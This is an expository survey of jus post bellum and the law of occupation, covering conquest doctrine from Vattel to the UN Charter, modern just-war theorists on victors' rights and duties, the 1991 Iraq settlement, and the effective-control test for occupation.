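# Justice After War and the Law of Occupation as Limits on Victors

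## From the right of conquest to occupation without sovereignty

Two bodies of rules limit what the winner of a war may do with the people and territory it controls. *Jus post bellum* ("justice after war") is the part of just-war theory, the tradition of moral thought about war, that covers what a victor may, must and must not do once the fighting ends. The law of occupation is a part of international law, most of it written in treaties, that applies when a state's army holds foreign territory without the consent of the sovereign, the state with the legal right to govern there. The occupying state gains the power to administer the territory and owes duties to the people in it, but it gains no title to the land.

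Most of the limits on victors developed among states that could not expect to stay dominant. The winner of one war might lose the next, allies might come to the aid of the beaten side, and a badly governed province might revolt. A harder question is whether the same limits would hold for a winner that nobody could resist, such as a state that had used artificial intelligence to gain a decisive strategic advantage (a lead large enough to secure its preferred outcomes and keep the lead indefinitely). The history is directly relevant because international law long treated conquered land as the property of a winner that had ended all resistance.

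### Conquest as a title to land

Until the twentieth century, states recognised a right of conquest, under which a state that took territory in war and kept it could become its lawful owner. In *The Law of Nations* (1758), the Swiss jurist Emer de Vattel set out the terms of this right under two separate sets of rules. One, which he called the necessary law of nations, was natural justice and bound a ruler's conscience. It allowed only the side with a just cause to gain anything by war, and that side could keep only the equivalent of what the enemy owed it, including the costs of the war. If the enemy was treacherous and dangerous, the just side could also keep some towns or provinces as a barrier.

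The voluntary law of nations, the rules that states could hold one another to in practice, was looser. Under it, every acquisition made in a regular war was valid, whatever the war's cause. Vattel reasoned that nations have no judge above them, so if good title depended on a just cause, each side would declare the other a robber, and the losers could reclaim conquered land for ever as stolen property. He still thought an unjust conqueror was in the wrong, and compared him to a debtor who escapes payment because the creditor has waited too long to sue.

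Vattel wrote that captured land passed to the enemy who took control of it, but that the acquisition became "stable and perfect" only through a peace treaty or the entire submission and extinction of the losing state. Until then, a third country that bought the land did so at its own risk. The king of Prussia, for example, became one of Sweden's enemies by accepting the port of Stettin from the powers that had taken it from Sweden.

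For Vattel, the security of the conqueror's title stayed provisional, but the conqueror could already govern as the new sovereign. Some accounts therefore go too far when they read the modern idea of occupation into this passage. *Unearthing the Problematic Terrain of Prolonged Occupation* (Arai-Takahashi, 2019) traces how later lawyers described this older doctrine of "substituted sovereignty". According to these lawyers, an invader could force the inhabitants to swear allegiance while the outcome of the war was still open. This history is not settled, as the jurist Thomas Baty held that the doctrine had been dead in Europe since the end of the Middle Ages.

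Even total victory did not give the conqueror unlimited power over the population. Vattel called it a "monstrous principle" that a victor may treat a conquered people as property. He held that the conqueror's whole right came from self-defence, so the conqueror had to prefer the gentlest methods that would secure it and end harsh measures once the danger had passed. He also argued from prudence, citing an envoy from the defeated town of Privernum. When Rome asked what sort of peace his people would keep, the envoy answered that a peace on reasonable terms would last and that any other would not last long. This is a good argument, but it gives a victor reason for restraint only if the defeated can still do it harm.

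### Occupation becomes a separate status

The French Revolution gave lawyers a reason to distinguish occupying territory from having sovereignty over it. If a territory belongs to the nation that lives there rather than to a prince, defeating the prince's army cannot transfer it. In 1818 France's highest court, the Cour de cassation, applied this reasoning to France's own conquests. It ruled that the French occupation of Catalonia had not made the Catalans French, because there had been no formal act of union.

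The German jurist August Wilhelm Heffter turned this into a general doctrine in 1844. According to a contemporary's summary, cited by Arai-Takahashi, occupation during a war differs entirely from conquest. It suspends the previous government, but the invader does not become sovereign or acquire all of that government's powers. Heffter left one large exception for *debellatio*, the complete defeat of a state, after which the victor could take over state authority. He also expected victors to keep taking territory through peace treaties, because European states did so. In 1865 the Italian Pasquale Fiore drew the stricter conclusion, which lawyers now call the conservationist principle, that an occupier who merely stands in for an absent sovereign should leave that sovereign's laws and institutions in place except for limited reasons.

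Governments were slower. In 1850 US Chief Justice Roger Taney still wrote that conquest gives valid title for as long as the victor keeps exclusive possession. During the Franco-Prussian War of 1870–71, the German governor-general of Alsace told its inhabitants that the occupation alone had removed them from French sovereignty. Disputes over that war led to conferences at Brussels in 1874 and The Hague in 1899, where the delegates were divided between states likely to occupy and states likely to be occupied.

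The small states' only leverage was that their signatures would lend legitimacy to whatever the great powers' armies later did under the rules. In exchange, they obtained tighter limits on occupiers. Under the resulting Hague Regulations of 1899, revised in 1907, an occupier holds temporary, de facto authority, while sovereignty remains with the occupied state.

The Hague Regulations only postponed conquest. A victor could still demand territory in a peace treaty or annex the land of a state that had ceased to exist. In the Kellogg–Briand Pact of 1928, the signatories renounced war as an instrument of national policy, and the United Nations Charter of 1945 bars the threat or use of force against the territorial integrity of any state. Arai-Takahashi places the modern ban on annexation by force under that Charter rule. The Fourth Geneva Convention of 1949, which protects civilians in enemy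 hands, continues to protect people in occupied territory even if the occupier announces that it has annexed the territory. In Vattel's scheme, a treaty or the extinction of the enemy perfected a conqueror's title. Neither now gives a victor title to land taken by unlawful force without the genuine consent of those it belonged to.

Colonial powers long kept the benefit of this development among themselves. The limits on occupiers existed to protect a sovereign, and European governments did not recognise most peoples outside Europe as having one, so the limits gave those peoples little protection. As late as 1914, after ratifying both sets of Hague rules, Britain claimed sovereignty over Egypt and Cyprus on the basis of occupation. *The adoption of the 1949 Geneva Conventions* (Burra, 2026) argues that even the post-war rules on occupation, though an improvement, carried over exclusions from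 colonial ideas of sovereignty.

### Four roles for one victor

An example helps to distinguish the victor's possible roles. Suppose Upland has won a war against its neighbour Lowland, and Upland's army holds Lowland's coastal province, including its port, law courts and a large state-owned forest.

Upland is an **occupying power** from the day its army is in control. It has to keep order and see that civil life goes on. The courts mostly continue to apply Lowland's law, and the residents remain citizens of Lowland. Upland may take an ordinary yearly cut of timber from the forest but may not sell the forest. Lowland is still the sovereign of the province, although it cannot exercise its authority there.

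At the peace talks, Upland is a **party to a settlement**. It can ask for compensation, an unfortified coast or a lease on the port, but any terms it obtains depend on Lowland's agreement and bind Upland too. Upland could be a party without holding any of Lowland's land. Victors often negotiate while still occupying territory, however, which is one reason to ask how freely the other side consented.

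If Upland instead declares the province its own, it acts as an **annexing sovereign**. It issues passports to the residents, extends its own statutes to them and sells the forest to a timber company. In 1758, a treaty or the end of Lowland as a state would have made these acts valid. Today the declaration changes only Upland's domestic law. Under international law, Upland is still the occupying power and has the same duties as before.

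Finally, as a **trustee**, Upland would hold the province for the benefit of its residents, under duties of loyalty and account. The same soldiers might guard the same port, but Upland would have to use the timber money for the province's benefit and show how it had used it. The lawyer Allan Gerson proposed in 1973 that occupiers should count as trustees. How far existing law already treats them that way is disputed.

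The case also distinguishes control, sovereignty and annexation, which news reports often confuse. Control is a fact about who gives orders in a territory. Sovereignty is legal title to the territory, which a state can keep even when it has no soldiers there. Annexation is a state's claim that its control has become title. A UN summary of a 2024 opinion by the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, defines occupation by control alone, as a state's exercise of "effective control in foreign territory". Diakonia, a Swedish aid organisation that publishes guidance on the laws of war, therefore warns against inferring what an occupier may do from what a sovereign may do.

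A state can annex territory without announcing it. In its advisory opinion on the Palestinian territory that Israel has occupied since 1967, the ICJ (2024) looked at conduct as well as declarations. It found that Israel's policies and practices in East Jerusalem and the West Bank showed an attempt to acquire sovereignty over occupied land, and held that this was contrary to the ban on the use of force and the rule against acquiring territory by force. The opinion did not itself change conditions on the ground, but it settled the legal description of the facts, which other states need in order to decide what to recognise.

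### Moral principles and legal rules

Just-war theory has three branches. *Jus ad bellum* concerns when a state may go to war, *jus in bello* how it may fight, and *jus post bellum* how it should end the war and treat the defeated. The first two are old and have close counterparts in treaties. Theorists began treating the third as a separate branch only recently, although it has its roots in Augustine's fifth-century view that the purpose of a just war must be peace.

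Even when a moral principle and a legal rule cover the same act, the principle depends on the reasons for it and applies only where they do, while the rule binds a state because states have agreed to it or have long treated it as binding. The rule still binds in cases where the reasons for it seem weak. David Luban (2017), in *Just War Theory and the Laws of War as Nonidentical Twins*, traces several differences between the two to the special character of law. Law needs yes-or-no standards, and its rules come in packages, so changing one alone is not always practicable. Mid-ranking soldiers must be able to use the rules under stress, with no time to deliberate. People can also detach a legal proposition from its reasons and apply it in ways its makers never wanted.

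Suppose, in the Upland example, that Lowland has invaded three times from the coastal province. It is easy to make a moral case for letting Upland keep a strip of the coast as a barrier, and Vattel's necessary law, the stricter of his two standards, allowed it. Modern law forbids it, and so is harder on the just victor than Vattel, a leading moralist of the eighteenth century, was. The modern rule may well refuse some deserving claims. But Luban's last point counts in its favour, because any state could use an exception for barriers against dangerous neighbours by calling its neighbour dangerous, as most conquerors have been willing to do.

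### Why the law treats both sides alike

Upland has obligations to Lowland's province even if Lowland started the war, under a rule called belligerent equality. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which oversees the Geneva Conventions, defines this to mean that the laws of war apply equally to all parties to an armed conflict and impose the same obligations on them (ICRC, *Equality of belligerents*).

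The rule covers occupation as well as combat. Robert Kolb, a professor of international law at Geneva, explains in the Lieber Institute's *Exceptions to the Separation Between the Jus ad Bellum and Jus in Bello* (2025) that territory taken by an advancing army is occupied whether the army is committing aggression, acting in self-defence or carrying out a UN Security Council mandate. Other rules hold the aggressor responsible for starting the war, for example through sanctions. Kolb acknowledges four kinds of exception to the separation between the two sets of rules. He also notes that after the attacks of 11 September 2001 some argued that the laws of war should not apply to terrorists because they were "barbarians", but this argument did not prevail.

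Vattel gave the main reason both sides should have equal rights. Every government at war maintains that its cause is just, and no judge has the authority to decide between them. If only the just side had rights, each side would claim them for itself and treat the enemy's soldiers and subjects as criminals, and neither would have a reason for restraint.

Vattel concluded from this that both sides have the same rights and duties in the conduct of a war, and that either can gain good title by winning. Modern law keeps only the first conclusion. He drew the second because he thought no possession would otherwise be secure. The Charter secures possession by allowing neither side to gain title by force. The border stays where it was, so nobody has to decide whose cause was just in order to know who owns a captured province.

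Some philosophers reject belligerent equality on moral grounds. They argue that fighting for an unjust cause is wrong, and that harm done in its service cannot be proportionate because the goals it advances do not count as benefits to weigh against the harm. The argument is strong, but it leaves open who would judge which causes are unjust, and many who accept it do not propose to change the law.

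Self-interest also gives states a reason to want rules that bind every occupier, but a less durable one. It applies to a state that may one day be occupied itself, and this prospect drove the small states at The Hague. A power that could never lose a province would have no such stake. Vattel's argument would apply to that power with more force, because nobody could contest its verdict on the justice of its own cause. The plainest argument for equal duties would also apply, which is that the people of an occupied province mostly did not choose the war, and need food, courts and safe streets whoever began it.

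## What just-war theory allows and requires of a victor

Philosophers had written about the rights of victors for centuries, but few had worked out a full set of principles for the aftermath of war before the Canadian philosopher Brian Orend began to do so around 2000. Much of the later debate responds to his principles. The version in his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *War* (2005), mostly assumes that a state has fought and won a just war against an aggressor.

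### Orend's principles

The purpose of the settlement is *rights vindication*, which means the victor should secure the rights whose violation justified the war, such as a people's right to its territory or civilians' right to life. If Lowland had seized an Upland valley, the settlement would have to return the valley and make it safe. Upland therefore may not use its victory to settle an unrelated grievance.

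*Proportionality and publicity* require the peace terms to be measured, reasonable and public, so a victor may not use the treaty to take revenge or hide what it has demanded. Orend thinks this generally also rules out insisting on unconditional surrender. *Discrimination* requires the victor to distinguish between the defeated country's leaders, soldiers and civilians. Civilians keep a reasonable immunity from punitive measures, so the victor may not punish the country with sweeping economic sanctions.

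Orend's principle of *punishment* calls for fair and public international trials for the leaders of a blatant aggressor, and for investigations and possible trials of soldiers on all sides who committed war crimes. A victor therefore may not prosecute enemy soldiers and excuse its own. His principle of *compensation* allows the victor to demand money, but generally not through a poll tax on civilians. The defeated country must also keep enough to start rebuilding, because Orend thinks impoverishing it leads to future conflict.

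*Rehabilitation* is the most controversial principle, as Orend concedes. It permits a victor to reform the institutions of an aggressor in proportion to how bad the regime was. The reforms can range from disarmament and police retraining to a new system of government. Orend sets four conditions for replacing a regime by force:

- The war was just and the victor fought it properly.
- The old regime was illegitimate.
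- The goal is a "minimally just" government, meaning one that its own people and other states accept, that does not attack its neighbours, and that makes a reasonable effort to satisfy human rights.
- The victor respects the laws of war and human rights throughout the process.

Rebuilding is finished when locals run a stable and minimally just government on their own. Orend estimates that this takes eight to twelve years, and he cites Germany and Japan after 1945 as evidence that it can succeed. Those cases are hard to reconcile with his other principles, because in both the Allies insisted on unconditional surrender, which his proportionality principle generally excludes. A victor that negotiates an end to the war, as he prefers, will seldom have enough control to rebuild the other side's government.

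The means of enforcing the list are also weak. Orend argues that a serious breach should lead at least to new negotiations or binding arbitration, and at most gives the wronged party a just cause for returning to war, if the other conditions for a just war hold. A defeated state can seldom carry out that threat, and it would be empty against a victor that nobody could fight. The warning about future fights has the same limit as the envoy's answer to Rome in Vattel.

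### How far a victor may remake the loser

Michael Walzer, an American political theorist, took a narrower view in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), the most influential modern book on the subject. He argued that the rights that justify a war also determine its goals. These include the right of every nation, including the enemy, to continue to exist and govern itself. A just war should leave people safer than they were before, since prewar conditions led to the war, but it should deal with a particular act of violence and then stop. Walzer allowed conquest and political reconstruction only against a regime like Nazi Germany, whose crimes went far beyond aggression. Even in that case, in his view, the Germans lost their independence only temporarily and kept their other rights.

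Gary Bass, in *Jus Post Bellum*, defends a presumption against remaking a defeated country. He argues that a victor has no right to reshape another state for its own economic, military or political gain, and that winning a war does not show that its culture or institutions are better. He adds that a war to transform the enemy is likely to become a total war, because nobody can remake a country without first taking it over, and that the victor has already worn down the enemy's forces, so it has less need to change the enemy's intentions. Bass still lets the victor interfere as far as it must to prevent another unjust war, for example by partly disarming the enemy.

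Bass's examples vary in quality. In 1860 France led an expedition to Ottoman Syria after massacres of Christians there. The other powers distrusted its motives and pressed Napoleon III to declare that his troops would seek no territory, exclusive influence or special trading rights. When the French wanted to stay past their deadline of February 1861, they had to call an international conference, which gave them three more months. This is a good example of restraint, although it owed much to rivals who could have made trouble for France. Bass also notes that Bismarck put no limit on the size of the French army after 1871, but the same settlement took Alsace and part of Lorraine from France, which makes it an odd model for a moderate peace.

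The presumption does not hold for genocidal states. Bass argues that a regime that tries to exterminate its own citizens has no claim to recognition, and that whoever defeats it has a duty, not just permission, to see that a different authority replaces it. Leaving the killers in power would undermine the purpose of the war. The victor must seek the population's consent throughout and answer to them for its actions.

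Bass would accept almost any rescuer while a genocide is under way, but he would not want an illiberal state to carry out the political reconstruction afterwards. He thinks Vietnam was justified in driving the Khmer Rouge from power in Cambodia and installing a government that did not commit genocide, but he condemns the arbitrary arrests and torture that followed. He leaves open what a victor may do to a regime that is aggressive or brutal but not genocidal, a category that includes most regimes that lose wars to their victims.

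In *After War Ends* (2012), the American philosopher Larry May defends a principle he calls *meionexia*, a Greek term for asking for less than one is due. The other theorists limit what a victor may claim, and May asks the victor to claim less than that limit allows. Suppose that Lowland's attack did ten billion dollars of damage and that Upland could rightly claim all of it. Under May's principle, Upland should settle for less if that will make the peace more likely to last. This advice is easiest to follow when the claims belong to the government. If the ten billion is owed to families who lost their homes, Upland's government would be giving up money that is owed to them.

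### Restraining the victor or requiring it to rebuild

In *The responsibilities of victory*, Alex Bellamy (2008) sorts writers on justice after war into two camps, though he notes that most move between them. Minimalists treat justice after war as a set of restraints on the victor. The victor may recover what the enemy took, protect itself and punish wrongdoers, but it may choose to do less. Maximalists hold that the victor also has positive duties, such as holding war crimes trials, governing a country whose government has collapsed, and helping to rebuild its economy.

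Minimalists can argue that a state may coerce another only to correct a wrong, so any coercion after that needs a new justification. Victors also have a long record of abusing wider mandates. Bass quotes Stalin's remark about the Second World War: "Whoever occupies a territory also imposes on it his own social system." A minimalist standard is also fairer to the victims of aggression. Bellamy imagines a state that has fought off an unjust attack and is too exhausted to occupy and repair the country that attacked it. It may have strategic reasons to help, but he sees no good reason to say it would be wrong to go home.

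The maximalist case is strongest when the victor has brought down a government. The police, courts and hospitals that depended on that government may stop working, and the victor's army may be the only body able to replace them. If the army does no more than avoid taking anything or harming anyone, people will die of disease and looting. A state that went to war to free a population from tyranny has even less reason to refuse to help, since it gave their welfare as its reason for fighting.

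Existing law gives the maximalists some support. The Fourth Geneva Convention, for example, requires an occupier to see to food and medical supplies, and governments knew at the time that this demanded more than restraint. Bellamy cites a complaint by Albert Clattenberg, who led the American experts at a 1947 preparatory conference. Clattenberg repeated a joke attributed to a Chinese Red Cross delegate, that China could cure its problems by adopting the new conventions and then persuading other powers to occupy it.

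Both positions have problems when their supporters apply them to every war. If nobody may intervene without the means to rebuild, Rwanda's poorer neighbours would have had to stand by during the 1994 genocide, although they might have been able to stop it. Maximalists also assume broad agreement on what a good post-war society looks like, and Bellamy thinks the powerful could present their own interests as that agreement. Minimalists have in mind two states fighting over territory or rights, but most recent wars have taken place inside states.

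Bellamy separates what a victor is entitled to do from what it is obliged to do, and varies the obligations with the kind of war. Every victor must avoid directly harming civilians or obstructing vital services. A state that fought only in self-defence owes little more, but one that chose to overthrow a government also owes reconstruction. If a just victor cannot afford to rebuild, or was only rescuing people from slaughter, the duty falls on international society, acting through bodies such as the UN Security Council. Evans (2009), in *Moral Responsibilities and the Conflicting Demands of Jus Post Bellum*, also thinks that post-war duties vary in scope, and that they widen when a victor has to occupy the defeated country.

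This removes much of the dispute, because a limit on what the victor may take is compatible with a minimum that the population must receive. The two still conflict when the victor can provide the minimum only by using powers that the limit forbids. For example, it might have to dismiss judges and rewrite the criminal code to restore the courts. The minimalist's worry about self-serving victors is most serious in these cases, and outside supervision matters more than the choice between the two labels.

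### Iraq after 1991

Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990 and declared it an Iraqi province. A coalition led by the United States drove the Iraqi army out in February 1991 and stopped well short of Baghdad. In April the Security Council set out the terms of peace in Resolution 687, and Iraq accepted them.

Iraq had to respect its border with Kuwait, give up its chemical and biological weapons and all ballistic missiles with a range over 150 kilometres, and promise never to acquire nuclear weapons. UN inspectors and the International Atomic Energy Agency were to check that it complied. The resolution also made Iraq liable for the losses its invasion had caused and created a fund to pay them out of Iraqi oil revenue.

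The settlement does well on rights vindication. Kuwait regained its territory and its government, and the coalition's members took no land. The terms were public, and they left Iraq sovereign and in control of most of its territory. The disarmament clauses went beyond restoring the position before the invasion, but Orend's principle of rehabilitation and Walzer's idea of a safer peace both allow that much against an aggressor.

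Discrimination is harder to assess. The Council had imposed a near-total trade embargo on Iraq in August 1990 and kept it in force until 2003, with exemptions that it later widened. Read literally, Orend's principle does not cover the embargo, because it concerns sanctions as punishment and the embargo's stated purpose was to make Iraq comply. The reason behind the principle still applies, because the hardship fell on civilians who had not chosen the war. Much of the responsibility for that hardship belongs to Saddam Hussein, who for years refused the UN's offers to let him sell oil for food and medicine.

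No international court tried Iraq's leaders for the invasion, so the settlement fails Orend's test of punishment. The coalition could hardly have met that test without marching on Baghdad, which it had decided against. Bass thinks that decision was right, because the coalition had undone the aggression and made the Gulf states reasonably secure. Others thought the coalition had a duty to remove Saddam. In the weeks after the ceasefire, his forces crushed uprisings in the Shia south and the Kurdish north, which is the strongest evidence against a minimal settlement in this case. The coalition had encouraged Iraqis to rebel and then left them with a government it knew was murderous.

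The UN Compensation Commission, which the Council set up to handle the claims, has left an unusually full record in figures:

| UN Compensation Commission | |
|---|---|
| Claims received | about 2.7 million |
| Amount claimed | $352.5 billion |
| Successful claimants | about 1.5 million |
| Amount awarded | $52.4 billion |
| Largest award | $14.7 billion, to the Kuwait Petroleum Corporation |
| Final payment | January 2022 |

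The Commission awarded about 15 per cent of what the claimants had asked for, because its panels rejected or reduced claims that they found unproven or overvalued. This was not an application of May's principle, since the claimants did not limit their demands.

Seth Lazar, in *Scepticism about Jus Post Bellum*, uses the Commission as evidence against making compensation a priority after war. He argues that such schemes favour people who know how to file a claim and send money to those who had most to lose, while the poorest go without. In his view, they also take the money from the wrong people, because a levy on oil falls on every citizen, including children and opponents of the war. He adds that Saddam made his population suffer by refusing to sell oil as long as the Commission would take 30 per cent of the proceeds.

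The record supports part of Lazar's argument. The Commission dealt with individuals first and paid many of them modest fixed sums for having had to flee, which partly addressed the worry about poor claimants. But the largest award went to a state-owned oil company in a rich country. Although Lazar dates the last payments to 2007, they continued for about fifteen more years, which strengthens his point about who pays. An Iraqi born in the year of the war was about thirty when Iraq finished paying, and had by then lived through another invasion, an occupation and a civil war.

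### When the wrong side wins

Orend's principles and the 1991 settlement both have a just victor. If an aggressor wins, a common argument holds that it gains no rights from its victory but still has duties to the people it has defeated. One can set it out as follows:

1. A victor's right to impose terms comes from the wrong that justified its war.
2. An unjust victor had no such wrong to correct.
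3. Therefore its victory gives it no right to impose terms. It may not demand territory, payment for the costs of its own attack, or a new government.
4. A victor's duties to the people of a defeated country come from the harm it has done them and the control it has over them.
5. An unjust victor has harmed them without justification, and it controls them.
6. Therefore it owes them at least the protection that a just victor would owe, and in addition it must withdraw and repair what it can.

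A victor's rights and duties have different grounds, so an aggressor that wins can lose the rights and still have the duties. Similarly, a kidnapper must feed his captive, but doing so gives him no right to keep holding them.

Some versions of the argument go further. Orend has written of aggression, "Once you're an aggressor in war, everything is lost to you morally." Cécile Fabre (2014), in *War's Aftermath and the Ethics of War*, thinks this goes too far. In her example, state A has a just cause against state B, which has none. A's forces deliberately kill 50,000 of B's civilians and needlessly destroy $20 billion of property, while B kills 5,000 of A's civilians and destroys $2 billion of property. B has a claim for the massacres and the needless destruction, but not for the damage that A did rightfully. So an unjust side can have post-war rights, provided that they come from the other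 side's crimes and not from its own success. This doesn't undermine the third step of the argument, which concerns only what victory confers.

Fabre thinks an aggressor can often validly sign a peace treaty. If injustice automatically disqualified a government from negotiating, the war might continue, and the weakest people on both sides would suffer most. But some governments have done such terrible things that nobody affected could reasonably trust them to negotiate for their people. She offers this as one explanation of the Allies' refusal to deal with the Nazis.

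The duties in the sixth step cause a practical problem, because an aggressor told to protect a population needs power over it and may enjoy having that power. Lazar suggests that unjust victors should perhaps pay for reconstruction but not carry it out. Nobody can trust them not to exploit the power that comes with the work, and the defeated would see institutions built by an aggressor as illegitimate. Bellamy would likewise hand the work to international institutions, but both proposals need somebody to make the aggressor leave.

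Walzer had opposed the 2003 invasion of Iraq but still wanted to judge the occupation, so in his 2004 essay "Just and Unjust Occupations" he had to consider whether an unjust war could lead to a just peace. According to Bellamy, he treated the justice of the war and the justice of the peace as separate questions. A good peace cannot make an unjust war just, but the peace may be just in itself if, say, a misguided intervention has toppled a tyrant. Walzer thought this unlikely after a war of conquest, which is a form of theft. He used democratic theory to judge the peace, asking whether the people had chosen their government or accepted it as legitimate, and whether it was committed to the welfare of them all. Bellamy points out that this takes Walzer beyond his earlier minimalism, since a standard derived only from a war's just cause cannot be applied when the war had none.

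The law of occupation applies the same rules to every victor, whether or not its war was just, a principle known as belligerent equality. This gives an unjust victor powers that the moral argument would deny it, but the law can also hold that victor to its duties without first getting it to admit that it was in the wrong, which hardly any government would do. It is easier for such a victor to obey an order to keep the water running than an order to punish and fine itself, which Lazar compares to telling a thief to apologise to his victim.

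The equal treatment does not extend to the final settlement. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties of 1969, a treaty is void if a state obtained it by using or threatening force in violation of the UN Charter. The Convention does not rule out obligations that an aggressor incurs when other states act lawfully against it. Iraq's duty to pay Kuwait could therefore be valid, while a treaty in which Kuwait ceded an oilfield under an unlawful threat of force could not. The law agrees with the third step of the moral argument on this point.

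### Peacebuilding instead of post-war justice

Lazar has a more general objection. He distinguishes the grounds of a duty (the reasons for having it) from its content (what it requires). He accepts that fighting a war gives states special reasons to do something for one another afterwards, but he objects that Orend and others also derive the content of these duties from the war, so that the duties consist of reversing its wrongs through compensation and punishment. He argues that the most important tasks after a war are to relieve suffering and prevent resentments from starting the next conflict. These tasks call for a wider ethics of peacebuilding, to which just-war theory would be only one contributor.

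Some of his reasons concern scale. Even a just side kills innocent people and destroys their property, and he argues that in ordinary morality people owe compensation even for justified harm. A sailor who damages a private jetty while saving a crew from a storm should pay for the damage. If both sides have to pay for every wrongful death, the payments could cripple both, and investigating who did what would revive the quarrel.

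Lazar is equally doubtful about punishment by the victor. A leader who expects a trial only if he loses has a reason to fight to the end, and a court run by the winner will look like revenge even when it is fair. To test how much retribution matters, he imagines an enemy who will surrender only if granted amnesty, and suggests that refusing the amnesty may not be worth even one innocent life. He still wants aggressors and war criminals to face justice, but before legitimate international institutions.

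He rejects the idea that a state that intervenes to rescue people must rebuild alone because "you break it, you own it". Four people on a beach see a child drowning, and the strongest swimmer goes in. She drags the child most of the way back through a riptide until she is exhausted. The other three would be wrong to refuse to wade out because she had volunteered. In the same way, a state that has taken on the burden of stopping a genocide can expect other states to help with the aftermath.

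Fabre replies that Lazar overstates his case against the existing theories, whose defenders already worry about victors' justice and about making the poorest pay. May, for instance, has proposed an international fund to rebuild war-torn communities, paid for by everyone who was at fault in a war or wrongfully benefited from one. The money would go where the need is greatest, as Lazar wants, but guilt would still affect who pays.

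Fabre's other reply concerns the kind of peace at stake. Relations between Britain and Germany just after 1945 differed from those in 2014 because so many people on each side had recently been trying to kill people on the other. A theory that ignored what the two sides had done would treat the perpetrators and victims of war crimes as moral equals. She agrees with Lazar that a full account of post-war justice must also draw on theories of distributive justice and criminal law, but denies that this puts the subject outside just-war theory.

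Lazar seems right about how to spend scarce money after a war, and Fabre about why past wrongs still affect who should provide it. But neither dwells on the fact that peacebuilding, as a limit on a victor, has no stopping point. A victor vindicating rights is finished once it has restored the valley, whereas one building a stable peace can always find another resentment to remove if it wants to stay. Lazar guards against this by giving the decisions to international institutions instead of the victor, so the forward-looking view depends more heavily than Orend's on institutions that the victor does not control.

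### Whether any of this is law

Carsten Stahn, an international lawyer, has argued for a legal *jus post bellum* alongside the law on starting wars and the law on fighting them. Other lawyers doubt that such a body of law exists or is needed. Eric De Brabandere, for example, argued in 2010 that existing rules already cover most of what it would contain.

No treaty lays down a general law of post-war justice. The binding rules come from sources such as the law of occupation, human rights treaties, the law of treaties, Security Council resolutions and individual peace agreements. Orend himself writes that there is little international law on the subject apart from occupation law and perhaps the human rights treaties. Iraq had to pay in 1991 because the Council had ordered it to under the Charter, and no separate principle of post-war justice was needed. A lawyer can therefore accept every obligation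 in that settlement and still regard *jus post bellum* as only a name for rules from different sources.

States have also not agreed on what the wider duties would be. Bellamy finds no recognition in international law that belligerents must do everything maximalists expect of them, and he considers it premature to call *jus post bellum* a third part even of just-war theory. He also criticises the philosophers for almost entirely ignoring the law of occupation, which already limits victors in detail.

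Another reason to doubt that the moral principles should become law is that most of Orend's list gives rights to the side with the just cause. Writing that condition into the rules for governing a defeated country would bring back the problem Vattel saw in unequal rights, when the defeated are least able to contest the victor's claim to be just.

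## When control of a country counts as occupation

The law of occupation applies only once a foreign army's control over a territory passes a threshold. Governments often deny that they have reached it, because few want to be known as occupiers and accepting the label means accepting duties to the population. *Occupation and Other Forms of Administration of Foreign Territory* (Ferraro, 2012), a record of expert meetings held by the ICRC, notes that most occupying states have argued that the law did not apply to them.

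Article 42 of the Hague Regulations of 1907 sets the threshold. Under this article, an occupation exists once an enemy army actually holds authority over a territory, and it covers only the places "where such authority has been established and can be exercised". Lawyers call this test *effective control*, although the phrase appears in none of the treaties. A territory can be occupied even if the army declares no occupation and meets no resistance.

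### The elements of effective control

Michael Meier, who teaches law at Georgetown University, sets out the usual elements in the Lieber Institute's *Is Ukraine Occupying Territory in Russia?* (2024):

- Foreign forces are physically present without the consent of the government that was in place when they invaded.
- Their presence leaves that government unable to exercise its powers.
- The foreign forces are in a position to exercise authority in its place.

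Most of the experts the ICRC brought together in 2008 thought an occupation could not begin without "boots on the ground". An army does not need soldiers in every street if it holds the important places and can send troops elsewhere fairly quickly. But the experts did not think a navy or an air force could occupy a country by itself. Most also agreed that general military superiority was not enough. An army that could easily conquer its neighbour does not already occupy it, because the test is whether troops can impose authority by being there.

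Most of the experts thought that valid consent keeps occupation law from applying, which gives an invader a reason to seek consent. They discussed "engineered consent", where the intervening state arranges for its troops to appear welcome, and mentioned Czechoslovakia and Panama as examples. Most of them relied on the Vienna Convention's rule about treaties obtained by unlawful force to tell real consent from false, but they admitted that the rule is hard to apply. According to Ferraro, they thought that deciding whether a state had consented was mainly a political process.

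The Ukrainian advance into Russia's Kursk region in August 2024 shows that having troops on the ground is not enough to establish an occupation. Ukraine's commander claimed control of 93 settlements and 1,263 square kilometres. Less than three weeks into the advance, Meier concluded that this was not yet an occupation, because fighting continued across the area and the Russian authorities were still preparing regional elections. The best evidence for occupation was that Ukraine had opened a military office to keep order and meet residents' immediate needs. Russian forces retook most of the area by the following spring, before the question became pressing.

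Some lawyers would apply part of the law earlier. Jean Pictet, who edited the ICRC's original commentary on the Geneva Conventions, held that even a patrol with no intention of staying must respect the Fourth Convention when it meets civilians. Meier objects that this replaces control over territory with control over persons. Robert Kolb accepts a version of Pictet's view in the Lieber Institute's *Of Evolving Belligerent Occupation Law* (2026). He argues that an invading army can obey a prohibition, such as the ban on deporting civilians, from its first day, but cannot run a court system until it has firm control.

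### Governing or being able to govern

The main dispute about Article 42 is whether an occupier must govern the territory or only be able to. The Hostages case of 1948 supports both answers. A US military tribunal at Nuremberg tried Field Marshal Wilhelm List and other German generals for crimes that included killing hostages in Greece and Yugoslavia. The tribunal described occupation as exercising governmental authority to the exclusion of the established government, which suggests that an occupier must govern. But partisans had held parts of both countries for long periods, and the tribunal still treated those parts as occupied because the Germans could have taken physical control of them at any time.

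The International Court of Justice took the stricter view in *Congo v. Uganda* (2005). Ugandan troops had entered the Democratic Republic of the Congo in the late 1990s and fought alongside Congolese rebels. According to extracts in the ICRC's casebook, the Court looked for evidence that the troops "had substituted their own authority for that of the Congolese Government", but it did not require a formal military administration.

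The evidence of occupation was clear in the eastern district of Ituri. The Ugandan commander, General Kazini, had created a new province there in June 1999 and appointed its governor, and the Court held that it made no difference whether he had disobeyed orders. Uganda admitted that it had "administrative control" at Kisangani Airport, but the Court found no evidence that this amounted to occupation. It also rejected Congo's claim that Uganda had occupied other areas through rebel groups, because the evidence did not show that Uganda controlled those groups.

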